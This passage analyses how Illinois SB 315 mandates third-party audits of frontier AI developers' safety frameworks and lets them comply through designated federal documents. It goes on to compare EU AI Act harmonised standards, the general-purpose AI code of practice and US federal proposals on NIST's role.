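From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. Section 10 requires these developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a duty that starts the same day. It also requires transparency reports on new models and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in another section.

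The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may insist that the auditor read the material on the premises without taking copies.

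The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the audit method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials request access to the report, they also receive it "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to hold some. The attorney general could presumably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit.

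### A phrase borrowed from accountants

In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term for the standards maintained by a board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional association. Auditors of private companies follow them. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created a separate body for listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It writes its own standards, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and inspects the firms that use them. The Government Accountability Office publishes separate standards for audits of public bodies and public money.

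These standards cover how independent the auditor must be, how to plan the work, how much evidence is enough and what the report must contain. The auditor checks the accounts themselves against separate accounting standards, written by another private body, which cover matters such as how a company values its inventory.

If a court gave the Illinois phrase its technical meaning, the law would incorporate rules about bank balances and stock counts, and arguably only licensed accountants could sign the reports. The requirement for experience with frontier safety experts suggests that the legislature meant the phrase more loosely, perhaps as the methods that careful auditors in any field would accept. The AICPA's rules for "attestation" suit these audits better. Accountants use them to examine whether an organization has complied with a law or a contract, and they may accept the work only if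 the criteria are objective and measurable enough to apply consistently.

No body has comparable authority over audits of frontier AI safety. The act doesn't create one or give the emergency management agency power to write audit standards. It also doesn't license auditors or penalize careless ones. A developer that fails to have an audit performed "as required" faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so it could owe a penalty because the auditor it hired was careless.

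### Keeping a framework or having a good one

Illinois only requires auditors to check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, not whether the framework is good enough to prevent a disaster. The law firm Akerman calls the act "intentionally modest" for this reason.

A framework might state that the company will test each model on weapons questions before release and withhold any model that gives expert-level help on more than 5 percent of them. The auditor can check that staff ran the test on the version the company released and that the result was no more than 5 percent. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is adequate, which includes whether the questions are hard enough and whether 5 percent is a sensible limit. An auditor who thought a 50 percent limit was reckless would still have to report that a company that kept to it had complied.

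A few parts of the act bring the auditor closer to judging adequacy. As in California, a framework must contain actual protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real power, which requires judgment about how well the company works. Section 10 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with it thoroughly has to compare the company's public statements with its test results.

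*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines such auditing more broadly than Illinois does, as both verifying a developer's safety claims and evaluating the developer's systems and practices "against relevant standards". Illinois could not easily have required that evaluation, because it would have had to choose the standards.

### The objection that nobody can do it

Trade associations criticized the audit clause throughout the spring. In mid-May, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then specified who could audit and what the report had to include, but TechNet still objected that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

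NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked the governor for a veto. On its behalf, Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". She noted that no body certifies or licenses such auditors and that the bill provided no way to develop standards. CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) made the same objection in nearly the same words. In testimony a week before NetChoice's request, Bos had suggested that the state first study whether the necessary auditors and standards could exist, and start the audits only once they did.

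In that testimony, she also criticized a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of child safety risk, but the enrolled act contains neither. Her complaint that "meaningful" human oversight is undefined still applies, because the final text uses the phrase to help define catastrophic risk. But an auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised will seldom need to interpret that phrase.

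The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the objection weak. It argues that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will create demand for auditors and methods. Checking a company against its own framework is also much easier than judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, which makes it hard to believe that no developer could comply.

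The history of accounting gives the supporters some evidence. In 1933 and 1934, Congress required companies that sold securities to the public to submit audited accounts, but American accountants didn't adopt formal auditing standards until the late 1940s. In the McKesson & Robbins scandal of 1938, auditors had approved a drug company's accounts without inspecting its inventory, millions of dollars of which didn't exist. The law did help produce the standards, but early audits could be poor. Accounting also had an advantage that AI auditing lacks, because states had been licensing accountants since 1896.

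NetChoice's argument about uncertainty is stronger than its argument about impossibility. A developer can find a competent firm and get a serious report. But before 2028, it can't be sure the report will satisfy the audit requirement unless somebody publishes a standard that the attorney general accepts. The NYU center suggests that the emergency management agency issue nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. That would help a good deal and cost little, although a court would not have to follow it.

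The audits could also fail because companies promise too little. The NYU center quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company cannot break. An accountant applying the attestation rules might refuse to give an opinion on a framework full of such sentences. A refusal in the published report would embarrass the company more than mild criticism, so strict auditors could push developers to write clearer frameworks. But developers choose their auditors, and a lenient firm might accept a vague framework.

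### Who might write the standards

Supporters expect the large accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, to compete for the audits, according to Developments Today's *Illinois moves toward mandatory outside audits for frontier AI labs*. These firms know how to gather and document evidence and take responsibility for a signed opinion, but they have far less experience testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

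anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* lists the nonprofit evaluator METR, Transluce and AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) as members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research groups that test models. Researchers at the member groups understand the tests, but many of the groups rely on developers for early access to models, and a group that has criticized a company may wonder whether it will get access again. The act's ban on financial interests probably doesn't cover this dependence. It also doesn't clearly stop an accounting firm from selling consulting services to a developer it audits, which federal law restricts for auditors of listed companies.

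The best arrangement may be for an accounting firm to run the audit and hire evaluators to handle the technical questions. The act allows this because an auditor can show competence through experts it contracts with.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by AVERI's researchers, contains the most developed proposal for grading these audits. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, while a level 4 audit runs continuously and is designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, according to the summary in Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*. It also finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. Illinois's access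 clause partly addresses this. But the act doesn't mention levels, so a developer could choose the least thorough audit that a court might accept.

Governments produced a second text in July, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI (2026), the British member, describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance. A court looking for "best practices" could give the document considerable weight because no company wrote it. But the network's subject is measuring what models can do, and an auditor also needs to know how many test records to sample and what to do when a manager's account conflicts with the log.

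In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, described how its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own findings or add expertise. If Illinois courts treated that description as best practice, the audited companies would help define what counts as an adequate audit, a circularity also found in the first version of SB 1047.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, partly fills the gap in standards for auditing AI companies. It sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organization's management system. An auditor would have to adapt ISO/IEC 42006 to review a framework about weapons and loss of control.

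### Federal documents that count as compliance

Section 17 of the Illinois act, headed "Interoperability", lets developers comply by meeting designated federal standards. The emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, must designate "one or more federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents" on its website. A developer that chooses to comply through a designated document must declare this to the agency. The developer is then "deemed in compliance" with the act to the extent that it meets the document's standards, and failing to meet them violates the act.

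A document qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Illinois gives developers 72 hours. The document need not require reports to the state.
- It is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act.
- It requires large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

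The audit condition excludes most of what NIST publishes. A voluntary framework can "state" standards for reporting, which satisfies the first condition, but it doesn't *require* anyone to undergo an audit. The agency could interpret the condition to include documents that make audits mandatory for anyone who chooses to follow them. Without that reading, the words "guidance documents" would have almost no effect, but it gives "require" a broader meaning than usual.

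The audit condition also requires more than the act itself does, since Illinois's own audit doesn't cover incident reporting. Forkast points out that no suitable federal standards exist yet. The agency must therefore designate at least one document even though there may be none that qualifies, and a court would probably excuse the agency until Congress or a federal agency produces one.

California and New York have similar clauses that do much less:

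| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to designate | May, by regulation | May, by regulation | Must, on the agency's website |
| Equivalent incident reporting | Required | Required | Required |
| Purpose of the document | To assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Same as California | The same, in ways substantially equivalent to the act |
| Audits | Not required | Not required | Equivalent audits required |
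| What a developer is deemed to comply with | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The act |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required, at the same time | Not required |

Under California's *SB 53*, a developer that elects a federal document must still publish and follow its own framework. New York's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, also ensures that the state doesn't lose information when it lets developers report elsewhere. In both states, the federal document is more or less a substitute reporting form. NIST's October practices for AI incidents, which include notifying the government, could conceivably qualify in both if they call for notice as prompt and detailed as each state requires.

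Illinois offers a larger exemption on stricter conditions, which is a reasonable trade, but the act is unclear about how large the exemption is. Read literally, the text treats a developer that fully meets the federal document as having complied with the entire act. The developer could then stop publishing a framework, or stop notifying its staff of their whistleblower rights, even if the federal document dealt with neither. The agency must check that the document is equivalent to the act on incident reporting, audits and the general approach to risk, but not on these other duties. A narrower reading would deem the developer compliant only on subjects that the document covers. Courts should prefer this reading, because the legislature is unlikely to have waived protections without requiring a substitute.

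The section also doesn't specify whether a designation carries over to later editions of a document, which could cause trouble when documents are revised. In California and New York, if a document stops meeting the conditions, the state must revoke the regulation, and a developer's deemed compliance ends with it. Illinois only has the agency issue "updated guidance documents" on its website, and under the clause on deemed compliance, that status ends only when the developer withdraws its declaration. The agency could argue that a document it has removed from the list is no longer "designated", but it would have been better to put that in the statute.

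A developer that elects to follow a federal document takes on a duty much like the one in SB 1047's first version, because violating the outside guidance violates state law. Under the Illinois act, though, the developer chooses the duty and knows which document it has to follow. The act's penalty clause doesn't include failure to meet a designated document among the violations that lead to a fine, so the attorney general would have to show that the developer had also committed a listed violation, such as failing to report an incident to Illinois. This gap in penalties is smaller in California and New York, which put the election in the same section as the reporting duty and penalize any failure to report "as required by" that section.

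### Encouragement

Section 10 also copies a sentence from California's law that encourages, but does not require, developers to match industry best practices in their transparency reports. Developers face no penalty for ignoring it, and an auditor checking compliance with requirements has no reason to look at it. New York's amended act leaves the sentence out.

Illinois SB 315 uses nearly the same words for three different purposes. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they approach "industry-consensus best practices", but they may ignore "industry best practices" in their transparency reports. Only auditors must follow "best practices". The act defines none of these terms.

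### Licensed private verifiers

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given private bodies a larger role. In its early form, the attorney general would have licensed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" after reviewing each one's plan for keeping the risks of AI models acceptably low. These organizations would have set standards, certified models that met them and withdrawn certificates when developers fell short. Developers that chose to take part would have gained protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill does not appear to have become law.

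The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, in which private regulators compete for customers while the government sets the goals and polices the regulators. It addresses NetChoice's complaint, because a developer would know which auditors the state accepts and what they will test. Standards could also change faster than a statute.

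The weakness of this scheme is that verifiers would compete for business from the companies they judge, so a developer could choose whichever one certifies most easily. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. The scheme would depend on the attorney general having enough staff to spot a weak plan and being willing to revoke a license that several large companies were using. Illinois has the same conflict and no licensing, but its audit doesn't protect developers from lawsuits, so a lenient auditor there does less damage to injured people's rights.

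DLA Piper reports that a Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study independent verification organizations, and that a federal discussion draft would license such organizations to audit large developers.

### Brightmoor's first audit

Brightmoor took its lawyers' advice and published a framework stating that it uses its own biological-weapons test instead of its competitors'. In 2028 it hires an auditor.

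The auditor reads the test logs and finds that Brightmoor ran its own test on a version of the model from six weeks before the release, although it had promised in its framework to test the released version. This is a material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, Brightmoor has to publish it, with redactions, and send it to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The auditor has no reason to mention the competitors' test, because Brightmoor never promised to run it.

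Suppose instead that the logs are in order and Brightmoor's auditor, having only read them, reports full compliance. If three of the five firms that audit frontier developers repeat a sample of the tests themselves, the attorney general could argue that this has become a best practice of auditing, and that Brightmoor therefore never had the audit the act requires. Brightmoor would answer that three firms in a new trade can't make a method generally accepted, and it would have a good chance of winning.

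Suppose Illinois designates a federal document that calls for the competitors' test. Brightmoor can ignore the document and stay under the state's own rules. If it elects the document, perhaps to satisfy federal and state officials with one set of records, it must run the test or violate the Illinois act. But section 17 doesn't require a developer to give notice before withdrawing. Brightmoor could withdraw on Monday and release its model on Tuesday without the test, and Illinois could then hold the company only to its own framework. In California and New York, the election would not affect the test, because the election covers only incident reports.

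A certificate under SB 813 would have mattered more to the survivor of an attack. If the attorney general had licensed a verifier that accepted Brightmoor's own test, the survivor would have had to overcome the certificate before a jury could weigh the competitors' practice.

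## The EU AI Act: official standards and codes that earn a presumption

Illinois lets developers follow federal documents instead of its own rules, though those documents may not exist yet. The European Union has made a similar offer to manufacturers since 1985. Its legislators write broad safety requirements, private standards bodies write the technical detail, and regulators presume that a company that follows the detail meets the requirements. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses this method for "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring tools, credit scoring and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. For the large models that SB 1047 targeted, the Act relies for now on a code of practice with a weaker legal effect.

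### From requirement to presumption

The act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Other requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, must also have a quality management system.

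The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical standards, to supply the detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and the national standards bodies comment and normally vote on them. The Commission then reviews the substance of each finished standard, according to its *General FAQ*. If the standard accurately reflects the act, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

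That listing gives the standard its legal effect. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a system that conforms to a listed standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover" them. A company that sells a hiring tool and follows a listed quality management standard is therefore presumed to have a sound management system. It still has to show by other means that its training data are suitable and its tool is accurate enough.

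Providers may prove compliance without the standards, though most will find that slower and riskier. The standards also save some manufacturers the cost of an outside assessor. EU product law lets certain manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, which are standards written at the Commission's request. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do this only if it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the act's requirements for high-risk systems.

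### A list anyone can check

A provider in Europe can look in the Official Journal to see which standards earn a presumption, whereas a developer under SB 1047's first version would have had to work out which guidance was "applicable". Each listing names a dated edition, so a later edition earns no presumption until the Commission lists it too. The US Defense Department needed an emergency change to its contract clause to get the same control over which NIST revision applied.

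The Commission can also refuse a standard, and it has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the one American legislators cite most. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard was unsuitable for the act's quality management duty. The Commission found "foundational differences" in the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organization's own objectives, while the act addresses harm to other people's health, safety and rights. So a certificate that would have counted in a company's favor under Colorado's 2024 act earns no presumption in Europe.

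The Commission reviews standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. NIST's AI RMF would have difficulty meeting the first criterion because it lets each organization set its own risk tolerance.

The European Parliament or a member state can object to a listed standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep it, restrict it or remove it. Colorado's attorney general could have added frameworks to the state's list but could not have restricted or removed any.

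### The committee that fell behind

The standards meant for the public list have been delayed. In May 2023, before the act was final, the Commission asked for them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. JTC 21's presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, which would have left providers almost no time to apply them before those duties began.

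The committee explained that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and also found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC approved a faster way to publish standards, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft gets a positive result in the enquiry, the public comment round, they can publish it without the usual formal vote and save the comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. Critics quoted by the law firm CMS say that a smaller drafting group and shortened steps weaken the principle of consensus.

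The shortcut creates a further problem when the legal reference is fixed to one edition. If a commenter finds a real error, the flawed edition can still earn a presumption until the committee publishes a corrected one and the Commission lists it. That leaves the Commission's own review as the main protection against a bad text.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, on quality management, as the first standard to support the act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and the Commission listed it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It appears to be the only AI Act standard on the list so far.

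The others are at earlier stages. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May. The drafts on cybersecurity and on logging (the automatic records a system keeps) reached the same stage that month, according to iTeh Standards' catalog entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Standard | Subject | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July, listed in October |
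| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft open for comment from May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft open for comment from May; publication projected for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft open for comment from May; publication projected for May 2027 |

According to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The published count overstates the committee's progress because it includes background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, neither of which helps a provider show that its system complies.

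### If the standards never arrive

Under Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024), the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Following a common specification earns the same presumption. A provider that does not follow one has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which it does not have to do when it departs from a harmonised standard.

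JTC 21 has missed its deadlines, so the Commission has a good argument that it could use this power now. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if finished standards failed its review. Its reluctance is understandable, since it would need much the same experts and might not finish sooner. But because the Commission plainly prefers not to use the power, the standards bodies have little reason to fear it.

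### The high-risk duties move to 2027 and 2028

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators gave the late standards as a main reason, along with member states' delays in setting up national authorities.

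The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the standards. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties would have begun six or 12 months after the Commission decided that standards and other compliance tools were available. The proposal also set latest possible start dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected the link to standards and made those latest dates the actual ones.

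They were probably right, because under the Commission's plan a slow committee would have postponed the law, giving companies with experts on the committee a reason to be slow. Under fixed dates, delay hurts those companies too, because they will have to comply without a presumption. The risk is that half the standards will still be missing in December 2027. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have supporting measures ready in time, but the duties start whether or not it does.

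Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, so a late standard is less of a problem for a company that can launch before the requirements apply.

### A code for general-purpose models

None of the standards in the table is about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Commission's current request covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the act lets providers rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist.

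The act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could fine providers from August 2026.

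The Commission's AI Office organized the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work, and about a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The experts published the final text on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

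About two dozen companies signed the code within a few weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
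|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | CEN and CENELEC | The Commission | Independent experts, with companies and others taking part |
| Official approval | Listing in the Official Journal | A legal act of the Commission | A published assessment that the code is adequate |
| What a company gains | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | A recognized way to demonstrate compliance |
| If a company goes its own way | It proves compliance by other means | It justifies an equivalent solution | It shows other adequate means of compliance |

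A signatory therefore gets less protection than a company that follows a listed standard, because the Commission does not have to presume that the signatory complies. It can ask whether the company has done what the code requires and, at least in principle, whether that was enough to comply with the Act. Signing still helps in practice. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, while other companies can expect more requests for information. It must also take account of commitments a company made under the code when it sets a fine.

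The act originally allowed the Commission to strengthen the code's status by approving it through a formal legal act, giving it "general validity" in the EU. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into, among other things, how the Commission was deciding whether to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The July amendments removed the power. The legislators reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and earn no presumption. Their explanation mistakenly says providers may rely on codes under Article 54(2), which concerns companies' representatives in the EU. The intended reference must be Article 55(2), on systemic risk.

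### What "state of the art" adds to best practice

The safety chapter requires signatories to write a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing systemic risk and to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

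This addresses the circularity in SB 1047's first version better than California's legislature did, because a test that all the large developers have stopped using can remain state of the art as long as researchers regard it as the leading method.

German law has used a similar ranking for decades. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished generally accepted rules of technology, the state of technology, and the state of science and technology. The first depends on what practitioners accept, which officials can establish fairly easily. The other two demand more safety, but to apply them officials and judges must settle disputes among experts.

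The drafters accepted that drawback. The text has a fixed date, but what counts as "state of the art" changes over time, and nobody publishes a list of the methods that qualify. The AI Office is in a better position to judge than a court would have been under SB 1047, because signatories must give it their frameworks and a report on each model. It can compare several companies' private practices. The companies can't, so a signatory may learn only from the AI Office that its methods have fallen behind.

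Even the code's plainer parts need interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on a single commitment in the code. The commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it is sound. The report analyzes the wording as a lawyer would a statute, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A cautious company will probably treat the checklist as part of the code, although its legal status is lower than the code's.

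Suppose Brightmoor offers its model in Europe and signs the code, but wants to skip the biological-weapons test its competitors use. That test is at most best practice, and the code's introductory text recognizes other methods that a provider can show to be as safe or safer. Brightmoor may therefore use its own test if it can show the AI Office that its test is at least as good. SB 1047's first version had no such provision.

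Even if Brightmoor refused to sign the code, it would still have to run evaluations that reflect the state of the art, because the act itself requires them. It would also have less help in meeting that duty. The Commission can fine a provider for a breach up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. With revenue of $900 million, Brightmoor could owe up to about $27 million, compared with $1 million for breaking a promise in its California framework.

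### Who sits on the committee

Private bodies write the standards that earn the stronger presumption, and companies supply many of their experts. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to disclose their clients and make the committee's minutes public.

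The Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. This is limited evidence, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The "independents" may include consultants whose clients are large technology companies, and the complainants wanted to know whether they do. The figure also doesn't show which experts have time to write the drafts.

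The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical experience and that companies are the main users of those specifications. That is a good reason to include engineers from large companies but a weaker reason to conceal who they work for, particularly when the standards will affect job and loan applicants who aren't represented in the process.

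Public money offsets some of the imbalance. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for standards work of all kinds. Small Business Standards, which receives €1.65 million, leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. But the Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

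Seven Commission officials take part in JTC 21 as observers. They can warn that a draft departs from the act, but they have no vote and don't write the text. The Commission sees its job as checking that a standard fits the law, and says it has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that. Legal review and technical content are hard to separate in AI, because deciding how much bias a hiring tool may show is both a technical and a political choice.

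In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a harmonised standard, once listed, forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, so the court can interpret it. The case began with a youth center in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because the stone beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The contract required stone that met a harmonised standard. The court based its ruling partly on the Commission's control over the standard-setting process, which it expected to include detailed monitoring. American courts similarly consider government control when a legislature delegates power to a private body.

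The court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was good enough under the law of sale. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that follows a listed standard is safer from regulators but can still lose to a customer in a contract case. Ohio's cybersecurity defense does roughly the reverse, since it protects a company against lawsuits by injured people but not against regulators.

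The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on November 25, 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, she still asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

### Paying to read the law

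CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in their standards and sell copies through their national members, so readers may have to pay for a listed standard even if it is part of EU law. In 2018 the American nonprofit Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused on the grounds that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

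The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because citizens need to be able to find out what the law requires of a product. The ruling was about access to documents the Commission holds and did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted, so someone who obtains a copy may not be free to put it online.

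For the AI Act, the Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards once it has listed them, which should now include EN 18286. In its view, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so no overriding interest in disclosure applies and it must refuse requests for them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman observed in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Under the Commission's reading, a citizen can read the finished standard but cannot find out who argued for it. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

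American law reached a similar result through copyright. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting their standards online. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington held that posting standards without charge is fair use once the government has incorporated them into law. The ruling left the standards' copyright in place and did not require any agency to provide copies. American readers therefore depend on a nonprofit having posted the text, whereas Europeans can request it from the Commission.

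The American ruling applies less clearly to AI laws that make a standard optional. In an earlier decision in the same case, in 2018, the court suggested that free copying is easier to justify when people need a standard to know their legal duties than when it only helps them understand the law. The ISO 27000 standards on Ohio's cybersecurity list fall in between. No company has to follow them, but a person whose data was stolen has to read them to judge whether the company has a defense.

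The standards bodies reply that they need the income from selling copies. Volunteers and their employers contribute the expertise, but sales cover much of the cost of staff, meetings and editors. If sales fell, the bodies would have to charge members more or ask governments for money. This reply deserves to be taken seriously, because higher membership fees would favor large companies and so worsen the imbalance that Corporate Europe Observatory complains about.

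There is little evidence of harm, however. The Washington court noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years and that the plaintiffs could not produce an economic analysis showing lost sales. ASTM's sales had risen. Companies that build products tend to buy official copies because they want the latest edition and a license for their staff. Without free access, the person most likely to go without is a rejected job applicant who wants to check what a hiring tool's maker should have done, and she was unlikely to buy a copy anyway. Some standards bodies, including ASTM, already let people read incorporated standards online without downloading them. CEN and CENELEC could do the same for the AI Act's standards, and the EU, which already subsidizes their work, could compensate them for any lost sales.

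## Federal bills of 2026 and NIST's position as the source

The European Commission can remove a standard that the AI Act relies on. An American state whose law refers to NIST has no such control over NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department and changes with the president's policy. In 2026 members of Congress proposed that the department itself make or approve safety rules instead.

### An institute with three names

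The final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. If Newsom had signed the bill, that reference would have been out of date within a year. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidance had never been binding. He wanted the Center to be the industry's main contact in government and to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Center took its present name, which refers to super intelligence, in 2026.

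A court would probably have read SB 1047 to cover the renamed body. The bill would then have directed developers to an office whose mission had changed since California's legislators chose it.

Lutnick could act alone because Congress had never established the institute by statute. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* traces the institute to a 2023 executive order. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June 2026 draft bill would have written the Center into law and had the Commerce secretary appoint its director. That would have made the Center harder to abolish, though a secretary could still have changed its priorities by replacing the director.

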